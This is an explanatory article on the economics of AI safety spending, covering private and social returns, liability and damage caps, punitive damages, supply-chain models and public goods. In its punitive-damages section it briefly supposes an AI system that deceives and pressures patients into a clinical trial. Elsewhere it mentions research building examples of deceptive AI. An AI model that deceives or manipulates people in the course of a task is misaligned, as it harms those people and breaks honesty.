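# How AI safety investment is valued: financial return and public benefit

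## What is being valued, and for whom

AI safety spending is the money, staff time or computing power that companies, governments and donors use to make harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. An investor can value it by how much it earns the company that funds it, while a government, or anyone who would suffer the harm, can value it by how much it saves everyone exposed to the risk. These two values can differ by orders of magnitude for the same safety measure, so it matters which one a figure represents.

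### What the spending buys

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff check whether it has dangerous capabilities and "red-team" it, which means that people or automated systems act as attackers and look for weaknesses. Alignment research has the more basic aim of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Security work keeps outsiders from stealing the model, and after release, monitoring teams look for signs of malicious use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes these practices and some of their less obvious costs, such as the extra computing power that content filters need.

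A company can also invest in safety by delaying a release. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, as the L.A. Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). During such a delay the company loses sales and may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, but these losses don't appear on any invoice.

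It is not always clear what counts as AI safety investment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is a training method in which human raters' preferences are used to adjust a model's answers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that it began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful. It is not obvious whether its cost should be counted as safety or product development, so any total for safety spending depends on how such cases were classified.

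The benefit of AI safety work is harm that does not happen, which nobody can observe. If a company tests a model for help with weapons, fixes the problems it finds, and no attack follows, the testing may have prevented an attack, or perhaps nobody was planning one. To estimate the benefit, an analyst has to compare what happened with a model of what would have happened without the work. The data for building such a model are poor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence on how well current practices work in the real world remains limited, partly because of a lack of incident reporting.

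### Private and social returns

The private return on safety spending is the gain to the firm or investor who pays for it. The social return is the gain to everyone affected, including people who pay nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company spends $1 million on a filter that stops its model from helping intruders break into hospital computers. The filter saves the company $1.5 million in investigations and repairs, and saves hospitals $20 million in repairs and cancelled operations. The private return is $1.5 million and the social return is $21.5 million. If the company had saved only $800,000, the filter would have lost money for its shareholders, but the social return would still have been more than twenty times the cost.

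If the hospitals are not customers of the company, their $20 million is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Markets give firms reasons to protect their customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats this as the accepted view in the law and economics of product safety, with the caveat that firms underinvest in safety when buyers cannot find out how often a product fails. Firms have less reason to protect bystanders, because harming them may not reduce sales. For example, an AI system that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent causes the victims psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts.

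Some of the benefits of safety work are also public goods. A public good is a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort goods by these two properties and give international examples of each kind:

| | One party's use leaves less for others | One party's use leaves as much for others |
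|---|---|---|
| **Owners can shut others out** | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| **Nobody can shut others out** | Common good: fish in the ocean | Public good: a stable climate |

Safety work involves both public and private goods. A published method for testing models is close to a pure public good, but the computing power and the specialists that produced it are private goods, since a researcher who works full-time for one laboratory is not available to another. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety techniques are hard to separate from techniques that make AI more capable, and a government may keep those to itself to protect a technological lead. Where the benefit is public, every company and country has some reason to free-ride, which means letting others pay for the work.

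### Uncertain and later benefits

The expected loss from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size. If a company faces a 1% chance each year that thieves will copy its model, and the theft would cost it $500 million, the expected loss is $5 million a year. Security that halves the chance is worth $2.5 million a year to the company.

Benefits that arrive later usually count for less. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down later costs and benefits against present ones. At 3%, $100 due in a year is worth about $97 today, $100 due in ten years about $74, and $100 due in a century about $5. Net present value puts the pieces together. It is the sum of a measure's benefits after this marking down, minus its cost:

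NPV = −C + B₁/(1 + r) + B₂/(1 + r)² + … + B_T/(1 + r)^T

Here C is the cost today, B₁ to B_T are the benefits in each year up to year T, and r is the discount rate. Suppose the security measure costs $10 million now and works for five years. At a discount rate of 3%, its benefits have a present value of $11.4 million, so the net present value is $1.4 million and the company should buy it. At 10%, the benefits are worth $9.5 million, and the measure loses $0.5 million. The choice of rate matters far more when the benefits go to people who are not yet born, and economists disagree about what rate to use in that case.

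### Putting a value on a lower risk of death

Much of what safety spending protects, especially human life, has no market price. Economists value these things by willingness to pay, which is the most a person or society would give up to obtain a benefit. If a household would pay at most $60 for a smoke detector, its willingness to pay for the reduction in risk is $60.

From many such trade-offs economists estimate the value of a statistical life, which is willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) works through a small case on its page *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Take 100,000 people and ask each what he or she would pay to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying over the next year. Suppose the average answer is $100. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million. And since 100,000 people have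 each shed a risk of 1 in 100,000, the group can expect one death fewer that year. So the group would pay $10 million for one expected life. The same figure comes out for a single person:

$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

The term "value of a statistical life" misleads people, and the EPA has proposed dropping it for that reason. Nobody in the example has said what they would pay to save a particular person from certain death. In *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, Alan Krupnick of Resources for the Future, a US research institute, describes it as "the value of reducing your risk of death by a little bit."

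US agencies routinely use the value of a statistical life when they weigh regulations. The Department of Transportation (DOT) updates its figure for changes in prices and incomes, and DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Suppose an AI safeguard lowers the risk of death by one in a million for each of 330 million people. At the 2025 figure, the 330 lives it would be expected to save are worth about $4.7 billion, or $14.20 per person. The company that built the safeguard would collect the full $4.7 billion only if it could charge all 330 million people for the benefit they receive.

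The method is meant for small reductions in risk, which for the EPA means up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. At $14.2 million per statistical life, each person should be willing to pay $1.42 million to eliminate a 10% risk of death, which is more than most people have. Analysts therefore cannot simply apply the official figure to a disaster that might kill a large share of humanity.

### Catastrophic and diffuse risk

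A catastrophic risk is a small chance of a single loss so large that those who cause it could not compensate for it. One example is the risk that an AI model gives a novice enough help to make and release a biological weapon. The extreme case is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

The risk of an AI-assisted pandemic is hard to value mainly because its probability is hard to estimate. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so analysts have to rely on judgement, and the expected loss changes in proportion to the probability they choose. If one analyst puts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, their expected yearly losses are $1 billion and $10 million, and there may be no evidence that could show which is right. A company's own calculation will include losses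 only up to its damage cap, which is the most it can lose from a harm it causes, given its assets, its insurance and the law.

Diffuse risk is harm that consists of small losses to many people, often without a traceable cause. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes travel agencies whose AI customer service chatbot gives unqualified legal advice when somebody asks about cancelling a booking. If a million customers each lose $40 by following it, the total loss is $40 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $40, and many will never learn that the advice was wrong.

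Mistakes of this sort happen all the time, but analysts lack a count of them and an estimate of what each one costs. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because it may lie with the developer of the model, the business that built the application, the business that deployed it or the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

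The two kinds of risk may also be connected. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) disputes the usual picture of an existential catastrophe as one sudden, decisive event, and describes another route, in which smaller ethical and social harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. If such thresholds exist, valuing each small harm separately and adding up the results will underestimate the total damage, because the harms that push a society past the threshold do far more damage than the earlier ones.

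### Three questions

People often treat three questions about safety spending as one: whether a given measure is worth its cost, how much to spend in total, and who should pay.

To judge whether a measure is worth its cost, an analyst needs to know its price, how much it lowers the probability or size of a harm, and a discount rate. The security example above includes all three. A measure that does not work is worthless even if the risk it addresses is enormous.

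*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, models a benevolent planner who decides for the whole of society. It finds that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the probability were at the very bottom of the range that AI experts give. The paper concludes that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But the planner is paying for certainty of a good outcome, which no real investment can provide, so the result doesn't show how much risk the next billion dollars of research would remove.

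Even after the other questions are answered, who should pay remains unsettled. A policy passes a benefit-cost test when its total benefits exceed its total costs, and as the EPA notes, it can pass even if some people are worse off. In AI, the resource given up may be computing power instead of money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from research on more capable models. In its analysis, when capability research already has a large share of the computing power, reducing that share causes fewer months of delay, which makes research the more attractive source.

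### Safety as a product input, safety as a public benefit

On one view, safety is an input to a profitable product, and its return is the right measure of its worth. Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, supports this view with examples from aviation and computer security. Billions of people willingly board aircraft because decades of work made flying safe, and companies can do business online only because partners and users trust their systems. He expects AI to follow the same pattern and argues that safety will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone. Ralston runs a venture fund that invests in safety companies, so he stands to gain if he is right. Tsoy describes a mechanism that does not depend on goodwill. Accidents cost the businesses that use an AI model money, so a safer model is worth more to them, and its developer can recover part of that value through its fees.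 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar argument in the prospectus for its share offering. It wrote that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, as Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, but it also described the returns on its safety investments as unclear.

The opposing view is that safety preserves people's control over their own lives, public health and peace between states, which belong to no investor, so no investor can charge for keeping them intact. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little safety because the company bears the costs while the benefits spread well beyond it. On this view, a manager who calculates the return correctly will still spend too little, since the calculation leaves out most of the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues also acknowledge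 a weakness in the public framing, which is that the few developers and governments with the most power to act can use shared responsibility as an excuse.

Many writers hold that each view fits a different part of safety work. Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address the gravest dangers, including existential threats from AI systems with the wrong goals, and that these call for public investment. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and expressly excludes catastrophic risks. Even for everyday errors, the developer may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the whole gain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes public grants as essential for exploratory research, where a company pays a large fixed cost upfront and much of the benefit goes to others.

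Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and asked what reasons the companies had to do each kind of work. Research on human feedback, which can also improve the product, made up 39% of the papers. Three areas had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger commercial incentives: building small-scale examples of deceptive AI for testing remedies, studying risks from interactions between AI systems, and designing systems that are safe from the start. The count leaves out unpublished work, and there may be a lot of it, since companies have reason to hide techniques that make a model both safer and more capable from competitors.

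## Models of what safety earns for a firm and its shareholders

Safety can raise a company's profit in four ways. It reduces the accidents that the company has to repair or refund. It lowers the fines and damages that the company can expect to pay. Customers who trust a product buy more of it or pay more for it. And some governments and corporate buyers turn away products that fall short of a safety standard, so meeting the standard opens a market. For a single year the sum is:

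Private gain = accident costs avoided + fines and damages avoided + extra profit from trust and market access − cost of the measure

These models include accident costs, fines and damages as expected losses. The extra profit from trust is harder to estimate, because a company seldom knows which sales it would have lost without that trust. Double counting is also a risk, since one accident can lead to repairs, a lawsuit and lost customers.

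US courts have only recently begun to decide the first sizeable group of lawsuits about general-purpose models, as Ramakrishnan describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Legislators have responded mostly to harms such as suicides that chatbots allegedly induced.

### How a fine enters the sum

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

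Suppose this provider estimates that it has a 10% chance each year of receiving the maximum fine, and that a better testing programme would cut the chance to 4%. The programme would then save 0.06 × €600 million, or €36 million a year on average. If it costs €50 million, the other terms in the sum have to make up the remaining €14 million to justify it. In practice the saving would probably be smaller, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach and will not always impose the maximum.

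The Act also lets the Commission require a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market. If the provider earns a fifth of its turnover there, it could lose up to €4 billion a year in sales, which may worry its managers more than the fine does.

Fines suit diffuse harms fairly well because a regulator can penalise a company for breaking a rule without waiting for victims to sue. The cap on fines is a serious weakness for catastrophic risks, because a provider that carelessly puts trillions of euros at risk faces the same €600 million maximum as one that commits a much less dangerous breach. A fine also transfers money from the company to the government, so it benefits society only through the behaviour it encourages.

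### How much protection a firm should buy

The best-known model of this decision comes from computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) model how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. They suggest that the model could also help protect other assets, and its logic applies to an AI company that pays now to make a later loss less likely.

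The model needs four quantities:

- v is the vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if the company buys no extra security.
- L is the potential loss, which is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks.
- z is the amount the company spends on extra security.
- S(z, v) is the breach-probability function, the probability that an attack succeeds after the company has spent z.

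Without extra spending the expected loss is vL. Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar lowers the breach probability by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. The company chooses z to maximise its expected net benefit:

Net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

At the best level of spending, z*, the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. This is the first-order condition, in which S_z is the change in the breach probability per extra dollar:

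−S_z(z*, v) × L = 1

To say more, one needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb study two, a power form and an exponential form, in which α and β measure how well security spending works:

Power form: S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

Exponential form: S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

In the power form with β = 1, α = 0.00001, a potential loss of $400,000 and a vulnerability of 1 (any attack would succeed), the best level of spending is $100,000. This spending halves the breach probability, saving $200,000 in expected loss for a net benefit of $100,000. That spending is 25% of the original expected loss, the largest share a company should ever spend when β = 1. If the vulnerability is 0.5, the best level drops to about $41,000, or 21% of an expected loss of $200,000.

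For both forms, whatever the values of α and β (with β at least 1), optimal spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, about 37%. The exponential form makes it easy to see where this number comes from. In that form, every extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. Let x be the expected loss, in dollars, that the first dollar of spending removes. When x is greater than 1, the first-order condition gives:

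z* / (vL) = ln(x) / x

This fraction is highest for moderately effective protection, reaching 1/e at x = e. If x is below 1, the first dollar costs more than it saves, so the company should buy nothing. If x is 100, the company should spend only 4.6% of its expected loss, because a small amount of very effective security removes nearly all the risk.

Under the exponential form, with the same α and L as before, the company should spend nothing when the vulnerability is below roughly 0.1 or above roughly 0.7. Information that is nearly certain to leak costs too much to protect. Gordon and Loeb give the example of news that a company is trying to sell one of its units, which can leak through too many people. Some AI risks may be similar. If nobody knows an affordable way to reduce a risk, a profit-maximising company will leave it alone and spend its money on risks it can reduce more for the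 same amount, even if they are less severe.

Gordon and Loeb prove the 37% figure for particular functions and leave open whether it holds for every function that meets their assumptions. It also depends on having no new fixed costs. An AI company that has to build an evaluation team or a secure data centre before it gets any protection may be right to spend a larger share.

The model's most important limit for AI is that, as Gordon and Loeb say, it is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases of potentially catastrophic loss. They assume a risk-neutral company, one that cares only about the average outcome, and they consider this unrealistic when the loss could be immense. A company that dislikes risk would spend more. L also counts only the company's own losses. The 37% rule therefore does not cap what an AI company should spend to prevent a catastrophe,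 let alone what society should spend.

### The damage cap

A hypothetical safety measure costs $300 million for a year and cuts the chance of a $5 trillion loss that year from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The company that would pay can lose at most $400 billion.

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest possible loss** | $5 trillion | $400 billion |
| **Expected loss without the measure** | $5 billion | $400 million |
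| **Expected loss with the measure** | $2.5 billion | $200 million |
| **Gain from the measure** | $2.5 billion | $200 million |
| **Gain minus the $300 million cost** | $2.2 billion | −$100 million |

The company declines, and its calculation is correct. It would buy the measure only if it had more than $600 billion to lose. For the same reason, it would reject any equally effective measure costing between $200 million and $2.5 billion, even though society would want all of them.

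The cap distorts the choice even more when a measure limits the size of a disaster. Suppose a safeguard leaves the annual probability of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 but reduces the loss from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. Society gains an expected $4 billion a year, but the company gains nothing because either loss would bankrupt it. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in his Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once a disaster is large enough to exhaust a company's assets and insurance, the company has no financial reason to limit further damage.

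The general theory predates the AI industry. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyses injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, ℓ is the harm and y is the injurer's assets. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ. A risk-neutral injurer who must pay for any harm it causes, up to the limit of its assets, minimises x + p(x)y instead. Because y is smaller than ℓ, the injurer takes too little care.

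Shavell separates this mistake from the mistake of engaging in the dangerous activity at all. His example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may be wrong to build the plant, and it may also spend too little on the plant's safety. An AI company faces the same two decisions. Suppose releasing the model in the example above would create $3 billion of value in a year, and the company could keep all of it. The company would release the model because it counts only $400 million of the $5 billion expected loss, even though society would be better off without the release.

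Companies can also lower the cap on what they could be made to pay, by putting a risky business into a subsidiary with few assets or by borrowing against their property so that lenders are paid before victims in a bankruptcy. So a company's size at the time of a decision may overstate what its victims could recover later.

### Liability, insurance and punitive damages

The legal rule that decides when a company must pay can greatly affect its incentives, but raising the payment above what the company has does not affect them.

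Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that negligence gives a company with limited assets the stronger reason to be careful. Suppose that a court would count the $300 million measure as reasonable care and that the whole $400 billion would go in damages. Under strict liability, the measure reduces the company's expected payment from $400 million to $200 million. That saving is less than the measure's price, so the company declines it. Under negligence, the measure reduces the expected payment from $400 million to zero, so the company buys it. But the company then pays nothing for the $2.5 billion of expected harm that remains, and may still release a model that it should have kept back.

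This result depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that victims of AI systems will find negligence extremely hard to prove, because they must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and "don't build it" does not count as one under current US law. He therefore favours strict liability for some AI harms. Ramakrishnan would rather fix negligence law by letting a victim's case go to a jury without further evidence of the developer's fault if a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong. Shavell's analysis gives Ramakrishnan some support, at least for harms above the damage cap, because switching to strict liability without other reforms could weaken the incentive to take care, even though it makes cases easier to win.

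**Compulsory insurance** looks like a way round the cap. At a fair price, insurance against the $5 trillion loss would cost $5 billion a year. A company will not buy this voluntarily, because 92% of the premium would pay for losses it could never have covered itself. If the law requires the insurance and the insurer can see whether the company has taken the $300 million measure, the company will take it, because doing so lowers the premium by $2.5 billion. Even $1 trillion of compulsory cover would be enough, because the measure would lower the premium by $500 million. It is doubtful that insurers would sell cover on this scale.

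The insurer must also be able to observe how much care the firm takes. Shavell finds that compulsory cover makes things worse when it cannot. His example is a utility with $200 million in assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy. The policy protects the utility's own money, so it may skip inspections and staff training that the insurer cannot check. Without the policy, it would have had $200 million at risk. Insurers can verify that safety devices are installed more easily than they can verify good conduct. In AI, they could probably confirm that a company has a filter or a secure server room, but they would find it much harder to judge whether its researchers take a worrying test result seriously.

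In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could be compensated. Since a court cannot collect damages after such a disaster, his main proposal is that it award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when the same kind of failure causes a smaller accident. For example, an AI system running a clinical trial might deceive and pressure patients into taking part, and some of them might fall ill. They can sue, and the company can compensate them. But Weil would have the company pay punitive damages as well, because it released a system that it wrongly believed to be aligned and that could have done much more harm.

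*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a companion post by Weil, gives the formula for the award to one plaintiff:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the system was expected to cause. E_P is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of that elasticity over all compensable injuries. A plaintiff gets a smaller award if precautions against their injury would do little to reduce the catastrophic risk.

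In the worked example, $4.6 trillion of the possible loss lies above the company's cap, so N is a thousandth of that, or $4.6 billion. The $300 million measure would halve N. The company would save $2.3 billion in expected punitive damages and $200 million in ordinary liability. Together these savings equal the full social gain of $2.5 billion, so on paper the proposal solves the problem completely.

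Weil's framework depends on fairly frequent smaller accidents, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one that does $1 billion of harm, and that its elasticity is average. C_T is then $100 million, and the formula gives punitive damages of $46 billion, which the company can pay. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, C_T is $1 million and the award rises to $4.6 trillion. The company cannot pay that, so its ability to pay again limits the damages. Weil accepts that his framework would not work very well where companies expect few such accidents.

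The same problem arises at lower probabilities when the risk is extinction. Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 1 million chance of causing human extinction, whose maker should pay a millionth of the value of that loss. The US figure is $14.2 million per statistical life, though officials intend it only for small risks. At that figure, the lives of 8 billion people come to about $114 quadrillion, and a millionth of this is $114 billion. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, the bill would be $1.1 trillion, again more than the company has.

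Someone also has to estimate N. Weil suggests that evaluators test whether a model can follow a particular path to catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so, then add up the expected harm over all the paths they examine. The total would be a lower bound, because there may be paths nobody thought of. A jury would have to judge what a reasonable person could have known when the company trained or released the model, and jurors may find it difficult to do this without being influenced by the accident that brought the case to court.

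US law is also an obstacle, because courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislation is the more realistic route. He also worries that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the large risk, so he wants the elasticity to be weighted heavily.

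Ramakrishnan makes the more fundamental objection that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, when society depends on them to find those risks. An evaluation that reveals a danger can become evidence against the company that ran it. Weil's standard helps a little because it also covers what a company should have known, but a court will struggle to determine what an experiment would have found if nobody ran it. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and partly perverse, and that government or neutral experts must check developers' work in advance.

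In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives, because it addresses the core problem directly. However, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, he acknowledges that courts could not hold a leading laboratory responsible for harm that occurs because its progress pushed competitors to hurry.

Another remedy Shavell considers is making related parties liable, which for an AI company might mean a parent company or a major backer that can influence its decisions. Weil expects shared liability to raise the amount available for compensation by less than a factor of ten. In the worked example, a factor of 1.5 would bring the cap to the $600 billion break-even point, so even a modest increase could change some decisions, though most of the $5 trillion would remain uncovered. Shavell also discusses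 direct safety regulation, which works only as well as the regulator understands the technology, and criminal penalties, which can frighten managers whose companies have nothing left to lose. He considers all these policies imperfect and suspects that a combination would work best.

### A model provider and its customers

Assuming a single company with a single risk is a simplification. Most businesses that use AI rent a model from a provider and adapt it, so safety depends on spending by both. Tsoy models one provider that serves several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. The firms then decide how much training to add before competing for customers.

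Accidents raise a firm's cost for each unit it sells:

Cost per unit = a + b / n^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, n is the effective amount of safety data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. The formula has the same form as Gordon and Loeb's power function, but Tsoy derives it from scaling laws, which describe how AI models' errors decline as their training data grow. The provider's data help every firm, but each example helps a firm less than one of its own would, because it fits the firm's task less well.

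In this model, fines raise b, the cost of an accident. When firms do some of their own training and β is 1, the amount of safety data they aim for grows with the square root of b, so doubling b increases it by 41%. A higher b also lowers profits, so a severe penalty may lead some firms not to use AI at all.

Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the whole industry. A safer model lowers a firm's costs and lets it take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm, but its rivals' losses largely offset them across the industry. With five firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the formulas imply that each firm aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximise industry profit.

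"Overinvestment" here means only that the industry's owners would earn more if every firm spent less. Tsoy also calculates the level of investment that is best for consumers and companies together. In the same five-firm case, the firms fall about 3% short of that level. Firms exceed it when competition is fierce enough. The calculation leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy treats separately in an extension.

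The provider's fee returns only part of the value it creates, so it can invest far too little. If it captures half the surplus through a subscription and its data have a transferability of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1), it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry while the firms are also training their models. The firms would collectively be better off paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for the benefit to its competitors. A subsidy to the provider could help. Charging a subscription rather than by usage could also help, because it leads the provider to invest more.

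Tsoy's exclusion of catastrophic risks matters because firms in this model bear costs that rise with every accident and never reach a cap on damages. Evidence that competition makes chatbots more reliable would not show that competition makes catastrophes less likely.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a similar supply chain, with the more worrying result that a weak safety rule can make the final product less safe. In the simplest version of the model, a general developer builds an AI system to some level of safety and a specialist improves it further. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies share, and each company's cost rises with the square of how much it contributes. In this version, a weak rule can reduce safety if it applies only to the specialist.

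Suppose revenue per unit of safety and both cost parameters equal 1, and the companies split revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer builds safety up to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each earns about 0.19. If the government then requires specialists to reach at least 0.4, below the current level, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway or leave the market. The specialist does the minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer's profit rises to 0.20, while the specialist's falls to 0.04. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue in which both companies get something, some weak rule has this effect.

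Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. They could not have achieved this by agreement, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would have profited by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

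In Tsoy's model, unlike Laufer and colleagues', weak rules do not backfire. A minimum standard below what firms already achieve changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Tsoy instead assumes that the cost of training rises in proportion to the amount of data. Laufer and colleagues do include a bargain, but in their model the companies agree on how to share revenue before the developer invests, so the developer can cut safety and keep its share. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the fee after the provider invests, so a provider with a less safe model gets a lower fee.

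Which model is more realistic may depend on the contract. A developer that revises its access prices with each release looks more like Tsoy's provider, while a long partnership with fixed revenue shares looks more like the arrangement in Laufer and colleagues. Both results are theoretical, and neither has been tested against what companies actually spend.

### Shareholders who own the whole market

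The traditional view is that a company should maximise its profit and let its shareholders spend the money on good causes if they wish. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that this works only if shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. In their example, a shop sells high-capacity gun magazines, and shareholders who care about mass shootings would do better to stop the sales than to donate the profits to gun control. They propose that shareholders vote on such choices. The argument seems to fit AI well, since shareholders could not use their dividends to recall a dangerous model after copies of it have spread.

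Hart and Zingales's argument relies on shareholders having ethical concerns, but the universal-owner argument requires only self-interest. A large pension fund or index fund owns a small part of nearly every listed company, so when one company harms others, the fund bears some of the loss through its other shares.

Suppose a fund owns 2% of every listed company, and $2 trillion of the $5 trillion loss in the worked example would fall on listed companies, including the AI company itself. The $300 million measure reduces their expected losses by $1 billion a year. The fund's share of that reduction is $20 million and its share of the cost is $6 million, so it wants the AI company to buy the measure. An investor who owns 2% of the AI company and nothing else would gain $4 million and pay $6 million, and so would vote against it.

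This widens the calculation only as far as the fund's portfolio. The other $3 trillion falls on households, governments and unlisted businesses, and the fund has no financial reason to count it. If the measure cost $1.5 billion, society would still gain $2.5 billion, but the fund would oppose it. Diffuse harms to individuals, such as bad advice or abusive images, may hardly affect the portfolio.

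The fund may also be unable to change what the AI company does. Founders can keep control through shares with extra votes, and an index fund does not hold AI companies that have not listed their shares. Outside investors cannot easily tell which safety measures work. The fund's manager has only a weak incentive to try. If its fee is 0.1% of assets, a $20 million gain for its clients adds about $20,000 a year to its income, which would not pay for a serious campaign. Shareholders who own only the AI company could object that its directors were sacrificing their money to benefit other businesses.

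Universal owners also own the companies that hope to profit from using AI, so a delay that makes one model safer could cost them money across the rest of the portfolio. Their losses are also capped, although at a very high level, because a fund cannot lose more than everything it owns. In its accounts, human extinction is therefore no worse than a crash that makes all its shares worthless.

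## Models of safety as a public good

A pension fund that owns part of every listed company counts only the losses that reach its portfolio. Economists use the theory of public goods to work out how much safety a society should buy, based on what that safety is worth to everyone.

### How much to supply

The standard answer comes from "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", a 1954 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson described it as a mathematical version of a theory found in the work of Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

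Let G be total spending on a public good, and let B₁(G), B₂(G) and so on be its benefit to each person or country. Everyone enjoys the same G, so the benefits add up:

Net benefit = B₁(G) + B₂(G) + … + B_n(G) − G

The marginal benefit, MB_i, is what one more dollar of spending is worth to person or country i. Net benefit is highest when the last dollar brings exactly one dollar of benefit, counting everyone:

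MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MB_n(G) = 1

This is Samuelson's condition. If G is measured in units of the good instead of dollars, the right-hand side is the marginal cost, the price of one more unit. A country that pays alone and counts only its own benefit stops spending earlier, where MB_i equals 1.

Suppose three countries would all benefit from a programme that develops tests for dangerous AI capabilities. When total spending is G billion dollars, one more dollar is worth 5/G dollars to country A, 3/G to country B and 2/G to country C:

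| Total spending | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to C | Worth to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$2 billion** | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| **$3 billion** | $1.67 | $1.00 | $0.67 | $3.33 |
| **$5 billion** | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $2.00 |
| **$10 billion** | $0.50 | $0.30 | $0.20 | $1.00 |

Country A stops spending at $5 billion. B and C then pay nothing, because another dollar is worth only 60 cents to B and 40 cents to C. The best total for the three countries together is $10 billion. The additional $5 billion would have produced about $6.9 billion in benefits, so they lose about $1.9 billion because each considers only its own benefit.

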